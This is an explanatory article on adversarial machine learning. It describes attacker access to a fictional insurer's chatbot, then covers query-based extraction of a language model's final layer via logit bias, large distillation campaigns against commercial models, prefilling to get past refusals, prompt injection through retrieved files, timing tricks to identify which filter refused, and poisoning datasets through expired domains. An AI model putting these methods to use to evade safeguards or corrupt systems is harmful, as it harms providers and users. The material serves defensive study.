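# Attacker access to the components of a machine-learning system

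## The components of a machine-learning system and what an attacker can do to them

A machine-learning system is a computer system that learns part of its behaviour from examples instead of relying entirely on rules written by a programmer. Its central component is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets using the examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on such systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves break-ins on the underlying platform to ordinary computer security. Attacks often involve both, since an attacker who wants to tamper with the weights has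 to get into the server that holds them. What an attack can achieve depends on which parts of the system the attacker can read, change or query, and the phrase "access to the model" does not specify the parts or the kind of access.

"Access to the model" can describe very different abilities. A customer with a chatbot account can type questions and receive answers, while someone who has stolen an engineer's password can overwrite the weights file from which the operator serves every customer. The account holder can try to coax out a forbidden answer, test whether a certain person's records were in the training data, or collect enough answers to train an imitation, but none of this changes the answers other customers get. The thief can change every customer's answers without ever questioning the model, but cannot copy the weights if the password allows only uploads. The two attackers also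 call for different defences. A cap on questions per hour slows the account holder but does not hinder the thief. The thief may be stopped if the server checks a cryptographic signature on the weights file before loading it, though this check has no effect on the account holder.

### From data collection to output

A fictional but realistic insurance company runs a claims assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their claims. The company took a language model from an outside developer (the base model) and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on transcripts of past chats between customers and claims staff. When a customer writes in, the assistant looks up passages in a store of the company's policy documents and customers' uploaded files, such as repair bills and photographs. It keeps a separate memory for each customer and can call a tool to pay refunds. An output filter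 checks every answer before the customer receives it. The company logs the conversations and retrains the model on the logs once a month.

A component is a part of a machine-learning system that somebody can reach separately from the rest. How finely to divide the system depends partly on the purpose. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen assets in a typical production system, using the in-house platforms of Uber and Google as its reference. Seven of them come before training starts. The list predates today's chat assistants and does not include system prompts, memory or tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes all three, along with human operators, as parts of a language-model system.

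Data sources are the places where developers gather examples, such as websites, databases, sensors and a firm's own records. The insurer has never inspected the sources that the base model's developer used, but the old chats are its own. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, places a filtering and processing stage between the sources and the training set, in which people or programs remove duplicates, correct errors and attach labels. Someone who edits a web page changes a source, but whether the edit reaches a training set depends on when the developer collects the page and what the filter lets through. The training set consists of examples and, for many tasks, labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. At the insurer, an example might be a customer's message, and its label the reply that a claims handler wrote. Examples and labels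 should have separate entries because a contractor hired to write labels may have no way to change the messages.

Training code is the program that adjusts the weights, together with its settings and the libraries on which it relies. Google points out that framework code usually ships separately from the model, and that operators generally need it to run a model as well as to train one, so a single tampered library can do harm at either time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, called tampering with the learning algorithm "logic corruption" and thought an attacker with that ability very hard to defend against. (SoK is short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that puts earlier work in order.)

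Training produces the weights, which are numbers stored in one or more files. The outside developer has the original weights, the insurer has its fine-tuned version, and backups and partly trained versions may be stored alongside it. Only the deployed copy serves customers. A serving program loads it into memory and passes it each request. The running model is a separate component because a customer can send it messages without having access to the file. An attacker can also alter the deployment workflow to change how the model behaves after release, which Google lists as a separate risk called "model deployment tampering".

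A model's run-time context is everything it receives before it produces an answer. The system prompt, in which the operator sets out what the assistant is for and what it should refuse, usually comes first, followed by the customer's messages, passages from the document store, entries from memory and any results the tools return. Looking up passages and adding them to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the insurer change the wording of a policy without retraining anything. Vassilev and colleagues trace a weakness of this method to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence in an uploaded repair bill and a sentence in the company's system prompt reach the model in the same stream of text.

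A tool is a program that the model can call, here the one that pays refunds. It comes with a text description for the model and often with a credential for acting on other systems. Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that a deceptive description on a third party's tool can lead an assistant into harmful actions. The output filter may itself be a model, with its own weights, training set and suppliers. The last component is the logs, which Google notes may hold whole interactions, including data from connected tools. Companies may keep conversations for retraining because the patterns in live data drift. An insurer, for example, gets different claims after a winter of floods than after a dry summer. Bitton and colleagues describe frequent retraining on fresh data as the normal remedy in production, so what customers type can soon become training data.

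Not every list of critical components includes this loop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the components whose compromise undermines a system's security: the weights and system prompt, the mechanisms that isolate tools, the stored secrets and credentials, and the index and data stores used for retrieval. The list omits training data and logs. It may be enough for a system that never learns from its users' conversations, but at the insurer it would leave out the files used to train next month's model.

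### Read, write and query access

Even careful work uses the word "access" for several different abilities. Bitton and colleagues list eleven "access capabilities". One is access to the training data, but they don't say whether the attacker can alter the data or only read it. Another, access to sensor data, means being able to manipulate what a camera or other sensor picks up. Two more are the ability to send inputs to the model and get back a decision, and the ability to do the same and get back a set of scores.

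Read access is the ability to see all or part of a component's contents. Write access is the ability to add to, alter, delete or reorder those contents. Query access is the ability to send inputs to a running model or system and observe some of what comes back.

A person can have read access to a component without write access, or write access without read access. An auditor may be able to read the insurer's logs but not change them. A customer can add a file to the document store but, if the upload page shows nothing else, cannot read the files already there. Write access is also often partial, and this customer cannot delete the existing files. Papernot and colleagues observed in 2016 that attackers use access to training data either to mimic a model or to corrupt it. Corrupting a model this way requires write access to the data. Read access is enough to mimic it, which means training a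 surrogate model on which the attacker can test inputs in private before sending them to the real target.

Query access is different from both read and write access. The model can be written as a function *h* with weights θ, which maps an input *x* to the output *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). Reading the model means obtaining θ, and writing to it means replacing θ with some other θ′. Someone who queries the model chooses *x* and receives all or part of *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), without seeing or changing θ.

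A model's answers carry information about θ, so an attacker who collects enough of them can estimate weights or build a function that behaves much like *h*<sub>θ</sub>. This is a serious attack, but the results contain errors and the attacker must pay for the queries. Anyone who can copy the model file has no need for it. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who has downloaded a model and runs it locally. Stealing the model by queries does not apply there, because the client already has all of it.

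A query writes the customer's message into the run-time context, and probably a line into the log, but both are separate from the model. The message can affect the weights only if the insurer uses it in the monthly retraining. If the company switched retraining off, the same queries would leave the weights unchanged.

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and people judge a system against it. Of these, knowledge is the easiest to confuse with access. If anybody can download the insurer's base model, a stranger can study its weights and learn a good deal about the claims assistant without any access to the deployed copy, but changing the downloaded weights has no effect at the insurer. Conversely, a customer who uploads a repair bill has write access to the document store, quite possibly without knowing that the store exists. Bitton and colleagues list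 access and knowledge separately, but the top entries of the two lists nearly coincide, since "pipeline access" and "perfect knowledge" both include the training data, the algorithm and its settings, the model and its classifications. This overlap is natural if access means only the ability to read, because an attacker who has read everything knows everything, but the lists differ once access also includes the ability to write.

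Duddu and colleagues go further and describe an attacker by seven sets: objective, role, capability, optimization, knowledge of the model, interaction with the model, and knowledge of the data. They use "capability" narrowly, to mean whether the attacker follows the prescribed procedure and only observes, or departs from it. Their eight roles range from the owner of the raw data to the client who uses the finished service. A role suggests some access but doesn't determine it, since one client may download the weights while another types into a web page. Access doesn't determine the attacker's goal either. Their table of minimum requirements lists six different attacks that need only a client who can query the model and knows nothing about its internals.

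An attacker's resources, such as money for queries or computers for training a surrogate model, determine how much they can do with their access. The route is how they got that access, for example through a supplier or with an employee's password. It matters a great deal to whoever has to block it, but an attacker who can overwrite the weights can do the same damage by either route.

### The access matrix

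Computer security has had a notation for who can do what to each part of a system since the days of shared mainframes. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) uses a matrix to represent the many mechanisms that stopped one user's programs from harming another's. Each row belongs to a "domain", roughly a user or process with its own set of powers, and each column belongs to an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the domain's attributes for that object, such as "read" and "write". Later writers call the domains "subjects" and the attributes "rights". In Lampson's example, the first domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. When a program asks to read a file, the file handler checks the cell for the program's domain and that file, and refuses if "read" is missing.

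The example also has cells with the attribute "call", the precursor of query access. Lampson wanted systems to support proprietary programs that a customer "can only call, but not read", such as a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled. Companies that sell a language model's answers by the amount of text have a similar arrangement. Call access still allows some harm. Lampson named three ways in which one user can harm another: altering the other's data, reading it, and degrading the service that the other gets. Queries alone can degrade service. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker who can only send inputs makes a model use unusual amounts of time and electricity.

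For a single attacker, one row of the matrix is enough. Let *c* stand for a component. The attacker's access is then a function *A* that gives, for each component, a subset of the three abilities:

*A*(*c*) ⊆ {read, write, query}

*A*(*c*) = ∅, the empty set, means that the attacker can do none of the three. "Query" can appear only under components that run, such as the assistant as a whole, the output filter or the refund tool, because a file cannot be queried. The following rows show the access that three people connected to the insurer might have.

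| | Training set | Deployed weights | Running assistant | Document store | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | ∅ | ∅ | {query} | {write} | ∅ |
| Thief with an upload-only password | ∅ | {write} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Contractor who labels old chats | {read, write} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {read} |

Lampson's matrix records what a system permits and enforces, but *A*(*c*) has to record what the attacker can do, whether by permission, by theft or through a bug. Copying the company's permission settings is therefore not enough, because no administrator granted the thief's access. Lampson's entries also change only when a domain with the proper rights changes them, whereas in a machine-learning system somebody can gain influence over a component without any such change. The customer has ∅ under both logs and training set, yet the company writes every message into the logs and trains on it at the end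 of the month. This is derived access: influence over a component, or information about it, that somebody gains through another component. Finding it requires knowing how the components connect, which a row of the matrix does not show.

### Names for attackers' knowledge and for attacks

Researchers commonly sort attacks by how much the attacker knows, though the labels they use suit a single model better than a system of many parts. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights and the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface returns. Grey-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker might know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers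 study them to test systems and defences against the worst case.

The attacks themselves go by names that recur throughout the literature:

- Evasion is altering an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong or forbidden output, as when a customer retouches a photograph until the assistant accepts old damage as new.
- Poisoning is changing what a model learns by changing its training data or the trained weights.
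- A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present in the input.
- Model extraction is using a model's answers to recover its weights or architecture, or to train a surrogate that behaves like it.
- Membership inference is finding out whether a particular record, say one customer's chat about an injury, was in the training data.

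The name of each attack implies something about the attacker's access. Evasion requires some influence over an input and doesn't change the weights. Extraction and membership inference can be done with query access. Backdoors require more, because someone has to plant the behaviour and someone has to supply the trigger later. In their taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

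People use "poisoning" in different senses. Google applies it to corrupting the documents that an assistant retrieves. Natanzi and Tang complain that the term alone is too vague, since the target may be pretraining data, a document store, a tool description or a log. Limiting the term to corruption of what the model learns is useful in practice because deleting the bad examples does not remove what a poisoned model learned from them. By contrast, the model stops receiving a malicious file once somebody deletes it from the insurer's document store.

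## Query access: what an interface lets an attacker send and see

In the access matrix, a customer of the insurance company and a programmer who rents the base model from its developer would both have the entry {query}. The customer types into a box on a web page and reads the reply. The programmer's software sends requests to an application programming interface (API), a connection meant for other programs, and each request can include settings that affect how the model selects words. The reply may contain probabilities as well as text. Some attacks are available only to the programmer, so the entry needs to specify what the attacker can send and how often, what comes back, and which parts of the system lie between the query and the reply.

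### What the attacker can send

Chat assistants accept text, and many also accept images, which give an attacker finer control. An attacker can make one pixel of a photograph slightly brighter and observe the effect. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token slightly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give this as one of several reasons why older methods of copying a model, which make small changes to the input and measure the effect, do not work on production language models.

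The settings matter because of how a language model picks its words. Before it produces a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token on its list. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token *i*, the chance of choosing that token is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that many APIs leave to the user. With *T* close to zero the model picks the highest-scoring token practically every time, and with a larger *T* the less likely tokens turn up more often. A logit bias is a number that the user adds to the logit of a chosen token before this calculation, for instance to ban a word or to restrict an answer to "yes" or "no". When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI's API accepted a bias for up to 300 tokens at a time, anywhere from −100 to 100. A bias of 100 brings practically any token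 to the top.

Some APIs also let the user write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue it. Developers call this prefilling and can use it to make an answer begin in a certain format. An attacker may want it because models often refuse in their first few words, and prefilling lets the attacker write those words instead. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) points out that some production APIs return logits for the generated tokens, while others allow prefilling. A provider may also accept training examples through the same account, but fine-tuning counts as write access because it changes the weights.

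### What comes back

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. It sorts the feedback from an interface into three levels. A hard label is only the top class, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition program. Top-*k* feedback gives confidence scores for the *k* highest-scoring classes. It is common in commercial services, since one with tens of thousands of possible labels has little reason to send them all. The complete confidence vector contains a score for every class.

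To see how much the grades differ, suppose the insurer also has an image classifier that sorts photographs into old damage, new damage and no damage. A fraudster has a photograph of an old dent and wants the classifier to label it as new damage. The table gives the classifier's probabilities for the original photograph and two slightly edited versions.

| | Old damage | New damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
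| Original | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Edit A | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Edit B | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

If the interface returns only a label, the fraudster gets "old damage" three times and learns that neither edit was enough. If it returns the label with its score, the fraudster sees the score drop from 0.66 to 0.61 for both edits, but can't tell which edit is more useful. The full vector shows that edit A moved the photograph toward "new damage", while edit B moved it toward "no damage", which is useless to somebody claiming for a repair.

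The full vector also lets an attacker measure how strongly the output responds to an edit. If edit A changed the brightness of one small patch by 0.01 and the probability of "new damage" rose by 0.05, the slope is 5 per unit of brightness. An attacker who repeats this for many patches can estimate the gradient, the list of slopes that somebody with the weights could calculate directly. Labels are much less informative, except near the boundary between two classes. If the photograph had started at 0.46 for old damage and 0.45 for new, edit A would have flipped the label. Suya and colleagues explain that label-only attacks therefore usually begin with an image that the model already puts in the desired class, and then reduce its difference from the image that the attacker wants to use.

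The text of a language model's answer is roughly equivalent to a classifier's label. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the *p*<sub>i</sub>, usually for only a few of the most likely tokens. If the API hides them but the model picks its answers at random, an attacker can still estimate the probabilities by repeating a query. Suppose a language model did the insurer's sorting, with the probabilities in the table. The fraudster could submit each version of the photograph many times and count how often the answer was "new damage". Telling 0.25 from 0.30 this way would take about 640 submissions of each version, if the gap is to equal two standard errors. An interface that returns the scores would give both numbers in two queries.

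Cryptographers describe this kind of access with an oracle, a procedure that answers questions without showing how it found the answers. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, use oracles to define what an attacker may do when trying to infer something about a model's training data. With *h*<sub>θ</sub> for the model, as before, the oracle for an attacker who sees all the scores is

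*O*<sup>θ</sup>(*x*) = *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)

An attacker who sees only labels, and may ask only *N* questions, gets a more restricted one:

*O*<sub>N</sub><sup>θ</sup>(*x*) = argmax<sub>i</sub> *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)<sub>i</sub> for the first *N* queries, and ⊥ after that

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ⊥ means no answer. The notation can also describe other restrictions, such as an oracle that rounds its scores or responds only to certain inputs. It is useful because it requires the author of a threat model to write down exactly what the function returns.

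Attackers can also measure how long a reply takes to arrive, whatever the interface was designed to return. A formal oracle normally leaves timing out, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker learns nothing from it. They mention earlier work, from 2020, in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Such an attacker has more than query access, since ordinary customers cannot run programs on the provider's server.

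Attacks that use more feedback do not always succeed more often. Suya and colleagues compared attacks meant to force an image into one particular wrong class, with up to 100,000 queries each. They adapted a strong attack to the case where the interface returns the top label and its score, and it easily beat the previous best for that setting. However, an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat both. This is probably because little work has gone into the setting, for which the survey found only one purpose-built attack. It does not mean that scores are worthless to attackers, who are always free to ignore them. A defender who runs today's top-*k* attacks to measure the danger of returning scores will probably underestimate it.

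### Query budgets and adaptive queries

Some attackers cannot query the target before they attack. Someone who sends malware to a victim, for example, may be unable to test it on the victim's scanner first. Suya and colleagues call this "no interactive access". The attacker can only prepare the input elsewhere, typically on a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. At the other extreme, a model may run on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that protects the weights from the computer's owner. The attacker can then query it as often as the hardware allows. Most attackers fall between these extremes, constrained by the provider's rate limits, their budget and the fear of attracting attention.

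The number of queries an attack needs depends on its goal and on the feedback it receives. With the complete confidence vector, published attacks can cause many images to be misclassified in fewer than 100 queries, without targeting a particular wrong class. The limit of 100,000 in the comparison above applied to a harder goal with less feedback. Carlini and colleagues count tokens and requests separately, because providers usually charge by the token but limit the number of requests in a given time. An attack that sends a few long requests may therefore be faster but more expensive than one that sends many short requests.

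Attackers with interactive access can also normally choose each query based on earlier answers. In the insurer's case, a fraudster might have a series of photographs that blends gradually from a new dent to the old one, with the label changing at a single point. By testing the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on, the fraudster can narrow the position of the change to 1/1,024 of the series in ten queries. A fraudster who had to submit all the photographs in one batch would need 1,023 of them to do as well. Judging how much a query limit restricts an attacker therefore requires knowing whether the attacker sees each answer before sending the next query.

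Data that the attacker already has can replace some queries, so Suya and colleagues also include the quality and quantity of this data in their classification. Quality is whether the data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data the target was trained on. Quantity is whether there is enough data to train a useful model. The attacker can instead use a model that someone else has trained and published, which is more or less useful depending on how similar its training data was to the target's.

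Their survey found no attack designed for someone who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's data, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For example, a fraudster could easily collect thousands of pictures of damaged cars from the internet, but not the insurer's own claims photographs. Published query counts for attackers who start with no data may therefore overstate how many queries this fraudster would need.

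### Recovering part of a model through an API

In early 2024, it was an open question whether outsiders could extract exact weights from a large commercial language model. Researchers had already copied small networks almost perfectly, but their methods relied on features that production language models do not have. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models, with the company's permission. This layer turns the model's internal state into logits.

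For a prompt *p*, the model computes a hidden state *g*(*p*), a list of *h* numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get one logit for each of the *l* tokens on its list:

*z* = **W** · *g*(*p*)

The hidden state has far fewer entries (*h*, the hidden dimension) than the model has tokens (*l*). In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. Every set of logits is a mixture of the same *h* patterns. If *h* were 1, every set would be a multiple of a single pattern. Once an attacker has collected *h* independent sets, every later set is a combination of those, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the independent sets. When the team tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the correct figure, and then stopped.

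From the same answers, the attacker can also recover **W** multiplied by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker cannot recover **W** exactly because, for any invertible matrix **G**, the product **W** · *g*(*p*) equals (**W** · **G**) · (**G**<sup>−1</sup> · *g*(*p*)), so **W** and **W** · **G** cannot be told apart from the outputs.

All of this requires complete sets of logits, which no production API known to the team returned. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, which together were enough to recover the logits. A large bias lifts any chosen token into the top five, where its log-probability becomes visible. The log-probability differs from the logit by an amount that depends on all the other tokens, but this amount is the same for every token in the reply, so subtracting one token's log-probability from another's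 cancels it. Each query gave four new logits, since one of the five places went to a token used for comparison.

The team also worked out how the price would change if providers restricted the interface. They measured how many queries each logit took and how precisely the attack recovered it:

| What the interface allows | Queries per logit | Precision (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of bias; five log-probabilities returned | 0.25 | 23.0 |
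| Bias of 0 or −1 only; one log-probability returned | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Free choice of bias; no log-probabilities returned | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing log-probabilities made the attack need about fifteen times as many queries but did not stop it, because an attacker who can choose any bias can search for the value at which one token replaces another in the text. The attack with a restricted bias needed fewer queries, but its results were much less precise, even though the interface still returned a probability. What an output reveals depends on what the attacker can send, so a list of outputs alone does not adequately describe an interface.

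Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 to find the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) and $2 to find that of babbage (2,048). Extracting the whole last layer cost $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a far more important product, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that these dimensions were exact but asked them not to publish them. They estimated that extracting the full last layer of the two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it. The last layer is a small part of the model, and they saw no obvious way to extract more than a single layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it.

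OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023 OpenAI had already stopped users from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt, a combination that had revealed log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens. The paper suggested a similar rule for logit bias and log-probabilities, allowing either one in a request but not both. It also discussed removing logit bias or adding noise to the logits, but either change would make the API less useful to legitimate users.

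### Copying abilities from text alone

An attacker might want something other than exact weights. Researchers distinguish attacks that aim for fidelity, where the copy should give the same output as the original on every input, from attacks that aim for accuracy, where the copy only has to do some job equally well. A competitor usually wants accuracy. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, serves this purpose and needs no logits or special settings. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but distillation becomes a problem when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

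Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts came largely through resellers, one of whom ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

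A single request in such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek used some of its requests to make up for what the interface did not return. It had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. An attacker can therefore get scores from an interface that returns only text, though these are the model's assessments of an answer and give no exact information about its weights.

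Later figures were much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Keeping the strongest models away from suspect users did not entirely prevent distillation either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one case involving the company's Fable or Mythos models, and that case was distillation.

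The US government has made broader accusations. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It describes several routes to the models: the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, services that forward requests while obscuring the user's details, and premium subscriptions that teams of programmers share. Some of its details are hard to reconcile with known dates. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

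The number of exchanges shows how much text the accounts collected, but it is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they introduce new restrictions. The attributions also come mostly from the companies' competitors and the US government, and outsiders can check few of them. It seems well established that somebody harvested answers on a large scale, but it is unclear how valuable those answers were.

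In a newer case, attackers read model reasoning that OpenAI's system had given users only in encrypted form. Many current models write an internal record of their reasoning before they answer, and providers hide it because it would be valuable training material. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in plain text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, nobody broke the encryption or got into a database. The flaw was that the interface accepted encrypted material from a different conversation.

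OpenAI saw the first signs at the beginning of July 2026. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. It has since fixed the bug. The company linked a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot AI but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence for the link.

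Rate limits on individual accounts can fail when an attacker spreads queries across many accounts. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, each account sent up to about 860 requests a day, so a cap of 500 would have hindered it. In the OpenAI case, however, users averaged four prompts each over two days, and no cap that ordinary customers could tolerate would have stopped that. The important figure is the attacker's total across all accounts, which the provider can only estimate by working out which accounts belong together. The three agencies therefore recommend that companies pool their information about suspicious activity. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which makes each query less useful but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

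A provider can also restrict the output. Anthropic's new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The estimate is Anthropic's own and presumably covers only the distillation that the company recognises. Still, a tenfold reduction would be large for a measure that does not depend on catching every account.

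### Which component answered

The same model may be available through several interfaces. A fraudster who rents the insurer's base model from its developer can query something close to the bare model. Through the insurer's website, the same person reaches a fine-tuned version with a system prompt, a document store and an output filter. Some attackers try to extract the system prompt by asking for it. The assistant may refuse a question that the bare model answers freely, and the attacker cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it came from the model or a filter.

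McKenzie and colleagues write such a guarded system as a wrapper around a model *m*. An input filter gives each query *q* a score *f*<sub>in</sub>(*q*), an output filter gives the model's response a score *f*<sub>out</sub>(*m*(*q*)), and each filter has a threshold. The user receives

*m*(*q*) if *f*<sub>in</sub>(*q*) < *t*<sub>in</sub> and *f*<sub>out</sub>(*m*(*q*)) < *t*<sub>out</sub>, and otherwise an empty reply.

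They then classify attackers by how far they can deal with the components individually:

- In a separable system, the attacker can query each component on its own. This may happen when a provider offers its moderation filter as a separate service.
- In a semi-separable system, the attacker has to send every query through the whole system but can see which component blocked it.
- In an inseparable system, the attacker sees only what the whole system returns, with no sign of which component blocked a query.

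For a separable system, the access matrix would have {query} under the input filter, the model and the output filter. For semi-separable and inseparable systems, it would have {query} only under the assistant as a whole. The matrix does not distinguish these two kinds because they differ only in the feedback.

That difference can be accidental. Suppose the insurer's assistant had an input filter as well as its output filter, and the company gave both the same refusal that the model uses. The input filter could return it at once, while the model would take a second or two to write it and the output filter would have to wait for the model to finish. A customer who timed the replies might be able to tell which component had refused. To prevent this, the company would have to delay the input filter's refusals for about as long as a normal answer takes.

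## Reading and writing training data

The contractor who labels the insurer's old chats has both read and write access to the training set. Read access is enough to copy customers' private messages or collect material for a surrogate model, but the contractor needs write access to change what the claims assistant learns and how it answers. Some attackers can write without being able to read. For example, someone who posts text on a public website may add to a training set without seeing the rest of it.

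### What an attacker gains by reading

An attacker who can read the whole training set can look up a record and doesn't need membership inference. Partial read access can make inference about the rest easier. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that recovers one training example from a finished model when the attacker already knows all the others. In attribute inference, the attacker knows some details of a person's record and works out a sensitive one. If the insurer gave the contractor chats with the medical details blacked out, the remaining text might help the contractor recover those details by querying the assistant.

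Reading the training data can also help an attacker who intends to alter it. Some poisoning methods calculate which examples would do the most damage, which may require both the model and its training data. An attacker without them can use a surrogate instead. In an early case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers who knew a spam filter's training data wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. Once the filter had learned from these messages, it blocked more legitimate email.

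### Kinds of write access

Vassilev and colleagues define "training data control" as the ability to insert or modify examples. Deleting and reordering them can also change a model. If someone removed every chat in which an insurer's claims handler refused a refund, the insurer's assistant would learn only from approvals, even though every remaining chat was genuine. Few people can make all four kinds of change. A visitor to a news site can add a comment but cannot alter the article, while an engineer who runs the storage system may be able to do all four.

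An attacker may control the content of training examples but not their labels, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call a "label limit." For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus programs determine whether it is labeled malicious. An attacker who controls labels can insert a few mislabeled examples, and the model will learn the wrong answer from them. Under a label limit, the attacker has to craft content that misleads the model despite a correct label, and backdoors of this kind typically need more examples.

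In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Unusually, the text itself supplies the correct answers, so anyone who writes a document in it controls both the content and the labels.

An attack also depends on whether the attacker can write repeatedly and see the result. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning cases, all involving models that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, after less than 24 hours of conversation with users. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted variants of a ransomware program to the VirusTotal service until it misclassified the whole family. A spammer can send a test message, see whether it arrives, and adjust the next batch, but someone who plants a web page for a future pretraining run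 may wait months and never learn whether any model was trained on it.

### Public routes into a training set

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do by altering training data, but few on how an outsider would get the altered data into a large dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways to do this without relying on luck.

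One way to alter training data is to buy expired web domains. Many image datasets contain only links and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or legally risky, so each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old links. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in the published list. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

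That would have been more than enough for some attacks. The team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten such datasets to find out whether people still downloaded them. They recorded the requests without serving any images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

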